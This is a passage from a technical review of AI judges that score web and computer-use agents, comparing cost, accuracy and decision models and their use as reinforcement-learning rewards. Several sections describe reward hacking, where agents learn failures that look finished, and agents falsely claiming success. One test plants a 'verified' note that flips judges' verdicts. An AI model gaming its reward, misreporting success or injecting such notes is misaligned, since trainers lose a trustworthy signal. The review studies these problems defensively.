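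| Judge | Accuracy, hard | Balanced accuracy, hard | Accuracy, full set | Balanced accuracy, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, one call | 57.0% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash | 70.4% | 68.3% | 87.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one call | 67.3% | 67.0% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one call | 69.7% | 69.7% | 89.7% | 90.0% |

On the hard runs, VeriCUA raises a cheap model's accuracy by 13 points, to match Opus 4.8, but most of the gain comes from the model judging more strictly. The figures imply that it caught about 74% of failed runs, up from 44%, but recognized only 63% of successful ones, down from 86%. Balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, rose by only three points and stayed just below that of Opus 4.8.

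VeriCUA did better than a single call to Gemini 3 Flash on the hard runs but worse on the other 735, which were easier. By subtraction, VeriCUA was right on about 94% of the easier runs and the single call on about 99%. VeriCUA judged roughly 38 more hard runs correctly but got roughly 36 more easy ones wrong, so a developer would do better to search only the runs that look doubtful.

The search may explain little of the gain, even on hard runs. Sun and colleagues published how many runs VeriCUA's fallback verdict rejected and how many of those rejections were right. If those counts come from the same configuration, the fallback alone was right on 69% of the hard runs and 85% of the full set. Searching then added about one point of accuracy on the hard runs and 2.5 on the full set, and about 2.5 points of balanced accuracy on both. The fallback verdict was already much stricter than the standard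 *OSReward* judge, although each came from a single call.

More computation alone barely helps. Making the same call ten times scored 58.5% on the hard set, compared with 57.4% for making it once. VeriCUA scored 68.7% with a restricted budget, 1.7 points below its normal result.

Switching VeriCUA's search from Flash to the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its accuracy on the hard set to 73.1%. Balanced accuracy rose by less than a point, to 69.2%, so paying for the better model helped little on these runs. A single call to Pro scored 61.6% on both measures. CUAJudge got slightly worse with the stronger model.

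### When the extra tokens cancel the lower price

A cheap model that searches saves money only if its price advantage exceeds the increase in tokens. If a search takes k times as many tokens as a single call, it breaks even when

k = cost of one frontier call ÷ cost of one cheap call.

VeriCUA used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per trajectory on *OSReward*. Three ordinary judges together used 33,000 to 35,000 tokens in four calls, or about 8,500 per call, so k is about 42. At the *OSReward* prices given earlier, an Opus 4.8 verdict costs about 42 times as much as a Gemini 3 Flash verdict, and a GPT-5.5 verdict about 22 times as much. Searching with Gemini 3 Flash would therefore cost about 8 cents, the same as one call to Opus 4.8 and nearly twice as much as one call to GPT-5.5, and both of those models are more accurate on the full set.

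This estimate is rough because the single calls behind the prices may have been shorter than 8,500 tokens, and caching would make repeated input cheaper. The break-even price is easier to estimate. At 360,000 tokens per verdict, a model's average price must be below about $0.23 per million tokens for it to cost less per verdict than Opus 4.8, and below about $0.12 to cost less than GPT-5.5.

Few commercial models are that cheap. At input prices alone, without caching, 360,000 tokens would cost 9 cents with GPT-5-mini at $0.25 per million, 7.2 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna and 3.6 cents with GPT-6 Luna. A hosted 9-billion-parameter model at $0.04 per million would cost 1.4 cents. A long search is therefore affordable with a small open model, though Sun and colleagues did not test VeriCUA with a model that small. SeekJudge needs a much shorter search.

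Searching a live machine is far cheaper because files and database entries take fewer tokens than screenshots. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA used 39,200 tokens per run. By the same scaling, that would cost about 0.9 cents with Gemini 3 Flash, a fifth of the price of a GPT-5.5 call.

The delay is then a bigger drawback than the price. Each of these verdicts took 97 seconds, and the machine had to stay available throughout. Waiting 97 seconds after each update in a 200-update training run would add more than five hours, even if the laboratory checked all the attempts in parallel.

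### Writing down the requirements first

A judge can also improve by writing the success criteria before it sees what the agent did. Rosset and colleagues found that when one call both wrote the criteria and scored the run, the model fitted the criteria to the agent's behaviour. Their Universal Verifier, built at Microsoft for web tasks, writes the criteria from the instruction alone.

Bad criteria can do as much harm as missing evidence. In one task, the user asked for a concert in Nashville and songs by the artists on Spotify. An early version of the verifier also required ticket prices and links, and failed an agent that had done everything the user wanted. The team fixed this by allowing only criteria that the task requires. They also made each criterion independent, so that an agent doesn't lose points several times for one early mistake.

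The verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, then examines the few most relevant to each one. It scores the run once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots, and treats a mismatch as a possible false claim. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the figure on the page it had read was 2.8%. Finally, the verifier checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping basket.

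To test the verifier, the team built CUAVerifierBench from runs by the Fara-7B web agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 of the runs, and annotators from the browser company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table also includes results for two older judges running on the same model as the team's verifier.

| Verifier and model | False positives, 140 runs | Success recall, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | Success recall, 106 runs |
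|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 76% | 60% | 88% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 56% | 28% | 82% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 67% | 40% | 88% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 43% | 26% | 71% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 69% |

The stronger model made both older judges, WebJudge and WebVoyager, stricter but not always more accurate. WebJudge's balanced accuracy fell on both sets. WebVoyager's rose from 64% to 77% on the second set, close to the Universal Verifier's 80.5%. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their design explains the Universal Verifier's advantage. The design clearly matters, but the stronger model closed most of WebVoyager's gap on that set.

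Both sets of labels also favour the Universal Verifier, because the team developed it on the 140 runs and the annotators settled their labels for the other 106 after seeing its verdict and reasoning. Against the labels they gave before seeing these, its false positive rate was still only 5%, but it recognised just 38% of the successes. Some of the changed labels were probably corrections, since the verifier pointed out errors that people had missed.

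Checking so much evidence takes many model calls. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 calls, and 47 of them only rated how relevant a screenshot was. Rosset and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for the relevance ratings.

It is more promising to have a strong model write the criteria and a cheaper one score the run. When o4-mini did both, its false positive rate was 15% on the 140 runs. When GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria instead, the rate fell to 7% and success recall stayed at 75%. The drop is only about five runs, and GPT-4o hardly benefited from the switch. But the criteria depend only on the task, so a trainer that makes 16 attempts at each task would pay for the strong model only once per task.

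The cheapest way to do this adds one short call. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call it self-grounded verification in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. The model first uses the instruction and the opening screenshot to describe how a good attempt should go. It then reads the trajectory and judges it using that description. The method needs no training or extra tools.

They tested it on about 1,300 runs from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images. Checking programs determined the outcome of each run, after the team corrected errors in the programs for VisualWebArena.

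| Model | Failure recall, usual prompt | Failure recall, two steps | Success recall, usual prompt | Success recall, two steps | Balanced accuracy, usual prompt | Balanced accuracy, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% | 68% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 65% | 73% | 84% | 82% | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% | 74.5% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% | 77% | 82.5% |
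| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% | 86% |

Here the models' failure recall rose far more than their success recall fell, so they became better at telling good runs from bad ones, not just stricter. With the two-step method, GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better than GPT-4.1 with the usual prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched GPT-5. The frontier model also improved with the method, so the cheaper models still did worse when all of them used it.

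A description written in advance can't supply a missing screenshot, and it can make a judge too demanding. If the task is to buy the cheapest product, the judge may reject an agent that bought the right one without comparing prices. Andrade and colleagues regard some of these rejections as reasonable because the agent succeeded by luck, but they are errors for a developer who only wants to know whether the agent completed the task.

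### A cheap model with good evidence against a strong one with little

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of the effects of evidence and model strength. The researchers ran each of five verifiers with eight models on 100 recorded episodes in which a personal assistant handled requests such as auditing a user's subscriptions. People had labelled whether the agent met each of 2,586 criteria, and it had failed about 30% of them.

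The Sauron verifier keeps the full record outside the model's input and lets the model request small parts of it. To rely on a fact, the model must state the claim and where it found it. A separate check then fetches that source and tests the claim. It compares simple values directly and sends claims that need interpretation to a model call that receives only the claim and its source. In one episode, the agent's saved report gave Amazon spending of $1,147, but the account data it had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Sauron found both figures and marked the criterion as failed.

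Gandalf, the strongest of the other verifiers, can inspect the final files and data but not the record of the agent's actions. Autorubric reads only the request and the agent's final response. In the table, F1 measures how well each verifier finds failed criteria, and the costs are for all 100 episodes.

| Model | Sauron F1 | Sauron cost | Gandalf F1 | Gandalf cost | Autorubric F1 | Autorubric cost |
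|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.96 | $298 | 0.92 | $388 | 0.65 | $76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.95 | $415 | 0.92 | $450 | 0.68 | $80 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.94 | $60 | 0.91 | $85 | 0.65 | $8.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.94 | $64 | 0.90 | $69 | 0.65 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.94 | $430 | 0.89 | $800 | 0.70 | $44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.93 | $270 | 0.90 | $410 | 0.65 | $88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.91 | $7.80 | 0.88 | $8.91 | 0.64 | $1.70 |
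| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.91 | $149 | 0.90 | $173 | 0.65 | $31 |

Access to evidence mattered much more than the choice of model. Replacing the cheaper model, Luna, with the stronger Sol multiplied Autorubric's cost by 45 but raised its F1 by only 0.01, because even a strong model can't verify work it has no access to. Keeping Luna but giving it Sauron's access to the evidence raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.91 for another $6.10. Luna with Sauron also came within 0.01 F1 of Sol with Gandalf, at a fiftieth of the cost.

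Even with the evidence available, Sol, the stronger model, made fewer mistakes than Luna. With Sauron, Luna wrongly passed 63 criteria and Sol 21. Counting both wrong passes and wrong fails, Luna made about 1.3 mistakes per episode and Sol about 0.65. That difference matters if one wrong criterion can change the verdict on the whole episode. Luna also needed a longer search, reading 112 million input tokens to Sol's 67 million, but its lower price still made it 38 times cheaper.

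In tests of Sauron with Sol on a smaller set of criteria, hiding the record of the agent's actions lowered F1 by 0.15. Skipping the checks on claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Putting the whole record into the model's input raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost.

Searching saves less money when the verifier has to read nearly everything. On TRAIL, a benchmark in which judges look for 21 kinds of error in an agent's record, Sauron cost $841 with the model Sol, about twice as much as either rival with the same model. With Terra, a cheaper model, Sauron cost $202 and still found errors more accurately than either rival did with Sol.

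These results may not carry over directly to agents that work through screenshots. Sauron's episodes consist mostly of text and structured data, which are easy to search and check exactly, and all 100 came from one agent.

Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in recorded runs, such as false claims and actions that silently failed to save. Sauron caught 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean copies. Gandalf caught only 74%, even with the full record of actions. They ran this test only with Sol, so it doesn't show whether Luna would do as well.

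## Judges that answer in a single forward pass

Decision models read the record once and return a probability for each permitted answer without writing anything, whereas searching verifiers use more tokens and time to get better evidence. On text records of web agents, the best decision models separate successes from failures about as well as GPT-5.6 does with reasoning. They do worse when they have to work something out before answering. The judges in this section's tests were not shown screenshots, so the results may not hold for agents that operate a desktop or phone through images.

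### How the probabilities arise

In one forward pass, a language model runs its whole input through its layers and scores every possible next token. A generative judge picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token explanation takes about 300 passes, one after another. A decision model stops after the first pass. The developer supplies the record, a question and a fixed list of answers, and the software reads only the scores of those answers.

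Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Our Own Jev*, describe one of the simplest versions. The prompt gives each answer a letter and ends where the model would write its choice. If z₁ to z_K are the model's scores for the letters of K answers, then

P(answer k) = exp(z_k) ÷ (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose the question is whether the agent saved the spreadsheet, and the model's scores are 2.0 for yes and 0.6 for no. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39 and 1.82, so the probability of yes is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1.82), or 80%. Other designs add a small trained component, called a pointer head, that compares the model's internal representation of the decision with that of each answer.

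The developer can then choose how much certainty to require. The spreadsheet run passes at a threshold of 50% and fails at 90%. A generative judge can also output a probability, but it produces that number as text.

A threshold is easiest to choose when the model is well calibrated, meaning about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Shreyas Subramanian of Scale AI measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for judges comparing two responses. The gap was 1.9 percentage points for Jev, the first public decision model, and 3.8 to 8.7 points for the generative judges. Calibration on such pairs may not carry over to agent trajectories, so a developer needs some labelled runs to set the threshold.

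### The models of autumn 2026

TypeSafe AI introduced Jev on 15 September 2026. The company calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking. Jev is closed, and developers use it through TypeSafe's servers or a reseller. On 1 October, Jared Palmer released Kev, a family of open models with the same kind of interface, built on small Qwen models.

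Larger companies soon joined in. Perplexity released pplx-decider in two sizes, with 27 billion and 4.5 billion parameters. Cloudflare released Clef, Microsoft offers Decision-1, and Liquid AI offers d1. On 22 October, OpenAI announced its Decisions API, with a model built on GPT-6 Luna. By 25 October, one public leaderboard had 228 entries.

Image input is starting to appear. Liquid AI describes d1 as "now with vision" in an announcement cited by *Nudging Decision Models* (2026), but the studies of agent judging discussed here used only text.

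### The test on web-agent trajectories

Subramanian tested 14 decision models and four generative judges on the 292 *AgentRewardBench* trajectories mentioned earlier. Each judge read the goal, the address and action at every step, up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step, and up to 12,000 characters of the final page's accessibility tree.

The table shows eight of the judges. The ranking score is the probability that a judge scores a random success above a random failure. The other columns use a threshold of 50%. The failure recalls are calculated from the 92 successes and 200 failures implied by the published rates.

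| Judge | Ranking score | Success recall | Failure recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.933 | 54.3% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 (27B) | 0.921 | 70.7% | 90.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 0.918 | 65.2% | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| d1-ultra | 0.915 | 62.0% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 0.907 | 63.0% | 91.5% | 77.3% |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.895 | 53.3% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
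| Kev-4B | 0.887 | 88.0% | 78.5% | 65.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.874 | 34.8% | 98.0% | 88.9% |

The ranking score of pplx-decider is about the same as GPT-5.6's. It is lower than Opus's, but the difference could be due to chance. Jev scores clearly lower than Opus. Even Kev-4B, which runs on a laptop, ranks trajectories about as well as Haiku.

The default threshold hides much of this similarity. Jev accepted only 7 of the 200 failures but missed nearly half of the successes, while Kev-4B found 81 of the 92 successes but accepted 43 failures. Raising the threshold makes a judge stricter, but it cannot reject failures that the judge scores as highly as successes without rejecting those successes too. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its success recall fell from 88% to 29%.

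Kev-4B never gave an unwanted side effect a probability above 42.5%, so at the default threshold it flagged none of the 19 trajectories that had one. Lowering the threshold would produce some flags, but they would not be very useful, because Kev-4B's ranking score for side effects was only 0.617 and guessing would score 0.5. The generative judges also did badly. On the combined measure of precision and recall, Jev scored 35.3%, Haiku 34.0% and Opus 30.0%. Needless repetition was much easier to detect, and there Kev-4B scored 84.9% and Opus 89.6%.

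Long records can also be difficult for these judges. In a separate test, judges compared two responses to inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 78% at 4,000 tokens to 59% at 8,000. Across all lengths, Jev and pplx-decider both scored 70.8%, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 82.7%. Two other models, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, accept at most 32,000 tokens. The test inputs were not agent trajectories, but the results suggest that a developer should select the relevant parts of a long run and send only those to a decision model.

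### What the missing reasoning costs

Subramanian also used JudgeBench to separate the effect of skipping reasoning from the effect of being small. In JudgeBench, the judge has to identify the correct one of two answers to a problem in a subject such as mathematics or programming. Kev-4B's best score without a reference answer was 69.1%. Qwen3.5-4B, a general model of the same size and family, scored 65.6% when it had to answer at once. With up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.0%, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

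That improvement shows that small decision models lose much of their accuracy on these problems because they skip the reasoning, and that adding parameters is not the only way to recover it. But the reasoning model needed a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

Some questions about an agent's work, such as whether it pressed Save, mostly require finding one line in the record. Others require comparing several facts, such as whether the agent bought the cheapest product that met four conditions, and a judge is more likely to get these wrong in a single pass.

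Another model can do the reasoning in advance. When GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer for each JudgeBench problem, the decision models only had to check whether a response matched it. With these references, 11 of the 14 decision models scored 90.3% to 93.4%, level with GPT-5.6 judging with reasoning. This is similar to having a strong model write the success criteria once for many attempts. Reference answers work less well when a task has several good answers. On a broader set of prompts, most of the decision models did worse with a reference answer than with a checklist.

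*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off across 30 models and 105 tasks. Outside agent tasks, the largest decision models matched or beat fast commercial models with a quarter of the latency. A reasoning model was the most accurate but cost about 70 times as much as a fast model. Small decision models rarely completed tasks when they had to choose an agent's actions themselves.

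### Price and speed

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev 1.13 costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. At that price, the 51,200-verdict training run with 10,000-token records would cost about $22, close to the $24 for a hosted 9-billion-parameter model, so skipping the output saves little money. Most of the saving over a frontier judge comes from the low token price, which other small models also offer.

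In Subramanian's JudgeBench test, Kev-4B was 63.3% accurate, and 1,000 of its judgments would cost $0.09 at Jev's token price. Haiku 5.5 cost $0.29 and scored 69.9%, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost $6.76 and scored 93.4%. When the judge has to establish which answer is correct, a cheap generative model like Haiku 5.5 may be worth the extra 20 cents per 1,000 judgments.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports what models cost to run on 65,228 decisions that arise while agents work. Per 1,000 decisions, Jev cost $0.13, OpenAI's decision model $0.29 and GPT-6.1 about $9.80. GPT-6.1 scored 0.884. The open decision model Eikos-27B scored 0.795 at about 1.4 times Jev's cost.

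The saving is largest when a judge scores every step. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, used Jev to judge whether each action had made progress. One request holds up to 24 questions about the same text log, so a 50-step run takes three requests and a few seconds. This cost $0.039 per 1,000 steps. At that rate, scoring 2.56 million steps would cost about $100, compared with about $114,000 with GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough, because the Jev logs contained short pieces of text and the GPT-5.5 price came from requests with screenshots.

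Fan and colleagues also compared Jev with a frontier judge on samples from four text benchmarks for locating errors. The frontier judge cost tens to hundreds of times as much as Jev and was far slower. The delay would matter as much as the price to a developer who scores steps during training. These differences in cost and speed don't show how accurately either judge locates errors, and a cheap judge isn't useful if it points to the wrong step.

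Weng and colleagues built a judge at PayPal to sort about 148,000 records of AI coding sessions for use as training data. They added a small adapter and a pointer head to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained them on a frontier judge's labels. The judge read a brief text summary of each session, with the first 200 characters of the request, counts of tool calls and errors, and the types of file involved.

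The small judge took a median of 176 milliseconds per session on one A100 GPU. At an assumed $1.25 per GPU-hour, 1,000 sessions cost $0.06. The frontier judge took 1.77 seconds per session and cost $6.30 per 1,000. On 200 test sessions, the small judge agreed with the frontier labels 85% of the time on whether the session was coding work, 91% on whether it belonged to the company's own field and 68% on which of eight categories it fell into. The test did not cover whether the agent succeeded, so these results are little evidence of how accurately the small judge would judge outcomes.

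The tenfold gain in speed is based on the 176 milliseconds measured on the server. When a client sent 1,000 sessions over a network one at a time, they took 18.1 minutes, or 1.1 seconds each, only about 1.6 times as fast as the frontier judge. Weng and colleagues expect that sending requests in batches from a nearby machine would remove most of the extra time.

Savings shrink further when a decision model only decides which cases a larger model should handle. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) tested decision models at 11 points in agent software, from choosing a model to screening for private data. When used as gates in front of a larger model, they saved far less than simple accounting suggested, because every case a gate passes on still incurs the full cost of the larger model.

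### Scoring individual steps

Liu and colleagues tested how well these models recognise useful and useless actions in 462 trajectories from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The researchers labelled actions that achieved a sub-goal as milestones and actions that changed nothing as no-ops.

If a run had five milestones, they took the judge's five highest-scored actions and counted how many milestones were missing from that set. They did the same for no-ops, using the lowest-scored actions. The table shows the results for five judges that saw the whole run. Two are decision models, and the other three are the general models behind them, with reasoning turned off.

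| Judge | How it answers | Milestones missed | No-ops missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider 1.2 | Decision model trained from Qwen3.8-27B | 36.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Software reads the yes and no probabilities | 41.8% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Model writes a score | 49.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT Decisions | Decision model built on GPT-6 Luna | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Model writes a score | 54.1% | 78.4% |

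Both decision models beat the general model that wrote its scores, and they cost 43% and 28% less per score. The two Qwen rows use the same model without extra training. Reading its probabilities instead of asking it to write a number cut the share of no-ops it missed from 81% to 51%. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from reading probabilities, which a developer can also do with an ordinary open model. Extra training helped pplx-decider find more milestones but not more no-ops. The model was also about a third cheaper to run than Qwen with this method.

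Even the best of these judges missed more than a third of the milestones, and every judge missed more than half of the no-ops. The comparison included no frontier model with reasoning, so it does not show how much accuracy a developer gives up by choosing the cheaper judge.

How well Jev separated milestones from no-ops also depended on the question. When Liu and colleagues asked whether each action had made a useful contribution, its average score was 0.66 for milestones and 0.30 for no-ops. When they asked how likely the task was to succeed after the action, the averages were 0.63 and 0.58. A judge that can see the whole run has strong evidence of how it ended, so the second question has nearly the same answer at every step.

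Jev scored some steps more accurately when it could see what happened later. In one run, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but it put the mug away cold before heating it. When Jev saw only the run up to each step, it gave the premature placement 0.79 and the later step of opening the microwave 0.20. When it saw the whole run, it gave them 0.60 and 0.76. Jev is therefore better at judging finished runs than actions the agent is about to take, although it still gave the mistaken placement considerable credit.

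### Unstable answers

Decision models can change their answer when the options appear in a different order. On JudgeBench, swapping the two responses changed 7.7% to 12.9% of verdicts for the five strongest decision models and 38.6% for Kev-4B. The figure was 29.3% for Haiku and 1.4% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. This mainly affects judges that compare attempts, since a question about one trajectory has no second attempt to swap.

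*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that reordering the options could turn some correct decisions into wrong ones while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, so average accuracy can hide the problem. Voting across orders did little to correct Jev, and it cannot reveal an error that Jev makes in every order. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) attributes the order effect to cases where the model is unsure between a few options. Its remedy, Runoff, makes the choice independent of order without further training but does not remove a preference for particular option names.

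Text inside the record can also sway the judge. Subramanian added a note to wrong answers telling the evaluator that they had been verified. The note reversed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts and 49.0% of those from Mercury-Decide, another commercial decision model. For pplx-decider, d1-ultra and three others, it reversed at most 4.7%, close to the 0.4% to 2.3% for the four main generative judges. It reversed 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small generative model that did worse than any decision model. Agents often end a failed run with a confident claim of success, so developers should test a model for this weakness before relying on it.

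Repeating the same request causes fewer changes. Five hosted decision models made the same choice in 96% to 100% of 50 repeated comparisons. A provider can still alter the model between requests. When *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* repeated Jev's decisions five days later, 96.3% matched. The judge may therefore change during a training run that lasts several days, unless the developer can fix the model version.

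A wrong verdict is also harder to investigate when the judge gives no reasons. *Jevidence* (2026) presents a method that identifies the parts of the input that support an answer and adds 2% to 7% to latency. The method works with open-weight decision models, so a developer who uses a closed one such as Jev has to find the evidence some other way.

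## Small verifiers as the reward in reinforcement learning

A small judge can train an agent about as well as a much larger commercial model. In the most direct comparison so far, *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) trained the same web agent with different judges. The agent reached an average success rate of 68.4% when GPT-4.1 supplied the reward and 68.3% when a specially trained 8-billion-parameter judge did. With a judge of the same size but without that special training, the agent collected higher rewards but completed far fewer tasks. A judge's average accuracy explains only part of this difference, because mistakes that the agent can learn to trigger change what it learns, while random mistakes slow training down.

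### What wrong verdicts do to the reward

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the judge gives a reward of 1 for each attempt it accepts and 0 for each one it rejects. If s is the judge's success recall and FPR its false positive rate, the average reward is

s·p + FPR·(1 − p) = FPR + (s − FPR)·p.

The constant FPR is the average reward an agent would get if it always failed. GRPO cancels this constant by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that the remaining signal is scaled by s − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts successes and failures equally often. It also equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

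When J is positive, the judge accepts a larger share of successes than of failures. If its error rates also stay fixed, an agent that succeeds more often earns more reward on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with an error-prone judge mathematically and concludes that the errors then mainly slow learning. They reverse its direction only if J is negative.

Slower learning still costs money. The table applies the formula to the *OSReward* results given earlier. The last column estimates how many attempts a trainer would need to detect a given small improvement in an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, as a multiple of the number needed with a perfect judge. This number is proportional to q(1 − q) ÷ J², where q is the share of attempts the judge accepts.

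| Judge | J | Judged success when 20% succeed | Judged success when 30% succeed | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1.00 | 20% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.80 | 27% | 35% | 1.9 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 0.73 | 29% | 36% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.74 | 35% | 42% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.59 | 52% | 58% | 4.5 |

Whether a cheaper verifier saves money depends on how much each attempt costs. At 2.5 cents per attempt, OS-Shepherd-9B provides the same amount of signal as Opus 4.8 for less than a third of the total cost, even though it needs more attempts. The two break even at about 33 cents per attempt, and above that Opus is cheaper.

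J also falls when runs are harder to judge. On *OSReward*'s hard runs, it is 0.39 for Opus 4.8, 0.24 for OS-Shepherd-9B and almost zero for Qwen3-VL-235B. A judge that works well early in training may therefore give a much weaker signal later, once the agent no longer fails in obvious ways.

### When the agent learns what passes

The formula assumes that the false positive rate stays the same. In practice, a judge accepts some kinds of failure far more often than others, and training changes which kinds the agent produces. If failures of type i make up a share wᵢ of all attempts and the judge accepts a share φᵢ of them, the average reward becomes

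s·p + Σ wᵢφᵢ.

The agent can now raise its reward by succeeding more often or by replacing failures that the judge rejects with failures that it accepts. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which the judge accepts 90% of successes, 5% of obvious failures and 80% of failures that look finished.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 30% | 20% |
| Obvious failures | 60% | 20% |
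| Failures that look finished | 10% | 60% |
| Average reward | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 61% |

The reward rises by three-quarters while true success falls by a third, which is reward hacking. The agent does not have to intend this, because GRPO reinforces any kind of attempt that the judge accepts more often than the group's average. J falls from 0.74 to 0.29 but stays positive throughout, so a positive J does not prevent reward hacking once the judge's errors depend on the agent's behaviour.

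When a judge evaluates the same run again, 6% to 9% of its verdicts change. The agent cannot learn to cause these changes, so they fit the simple formula better than the judge's other mistakes, most of which are repeatable. Averages can hide repeatable mistakes, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found with agents trained on imperfect code tests. These tests did not measurably harm overall results, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, which were concentrated on tasks that the study could identify in advance.

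In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, without further training, to reward a simulated robot for assembling a nut. The reward it gave rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often judged the task complete too early, sometimes when the robot had only picked up the object.

To reduce false positives, the researchers had another model rewrite the judge's instructions and test each version on a few demonstrations, giving far more weight to avoiding false positives than to recognising successes. On a task in which the robot moves a can, the new instructions cut the false positive rate from 26.1% to 0% and success recall from 100% to 68.8%. The robot learned the task much better, even though J fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.69, and the simple formula would therefore predict slower learning. The true false positive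 rate is probably above 0%, because the researchers measured it on the same three demonstrations they used to choose the instructions. But the result supports using a strict judge for training even when its balanced accuracy is no higher than a more lenient judge's.

### A small judge against GPT-4.1

Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on live websites, using about 2,200 tasks. An attempt earned a positive reward only if the agent followed the required output format and a judge model accepted the result. Their usual judge, GPT-4.1, was a large commercial model but no longer a frontier one when they published in June 2026. A typical run used 43,200 verdicts, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents each.

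To replace it, they trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-4.1's reasoning and verdicts on 12,500 attempts from online training. On 500 other attempts from different stages of training, the small judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 as judge | Trained 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.1% | 68.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| DeepShop | 64.0% | 68.7% |
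| Average | 68.4% | 68.3% |

The averages are nearly identical because differences of about five points in opposite directions cancel out. The loss on WebVoyager may be real, since it is about two standard errors given the benchmark's 595 tasks. WebVoyager's scoring also relies on a model judge, which could share some of the training judges' mistakes. Still, both agents scored well above their 52.0% from before reinforcement learning, and nothing suggests that training with the small judge produced a worse agent overall.

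The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B judge led to clear reward hacking and the trained small judge did not, so size alone does not determine whether a judge can safely supply rewards. The small judge learned from GPT-4.1's verdicts and from the kind of attempts that an agent produces during training. Either could have helped prevent reward hacking, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

### A small judge against checking programs

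Wan and colleagues compared their small searching judge, SeekJudge-9B, with OSWorld's own checking programs as sources of reward. They trained two agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on tasks in Chrome, Impress and the operating system. They trained each agent separately in each domain, using 12 to 24 tasks for training and 12 to 23 others for testing. In other runs, the reward came from two further judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis.

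The checking programs measured success in every case. The test figures are averages over five tests taken during training, so they reflect how quickly an agent improved as well as its final performance.

| Source of the reward | UI-TARS, test | UI-TARS, training tasks | Qwen3-VL, test | Qwen3-VL, training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking programs | 22.9% | 46.6% | 30.2% | 56.2% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 28.0% | 38.9% | 31.6% | 48.9% |
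| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 37.7% | 25.1% | 45.5% |
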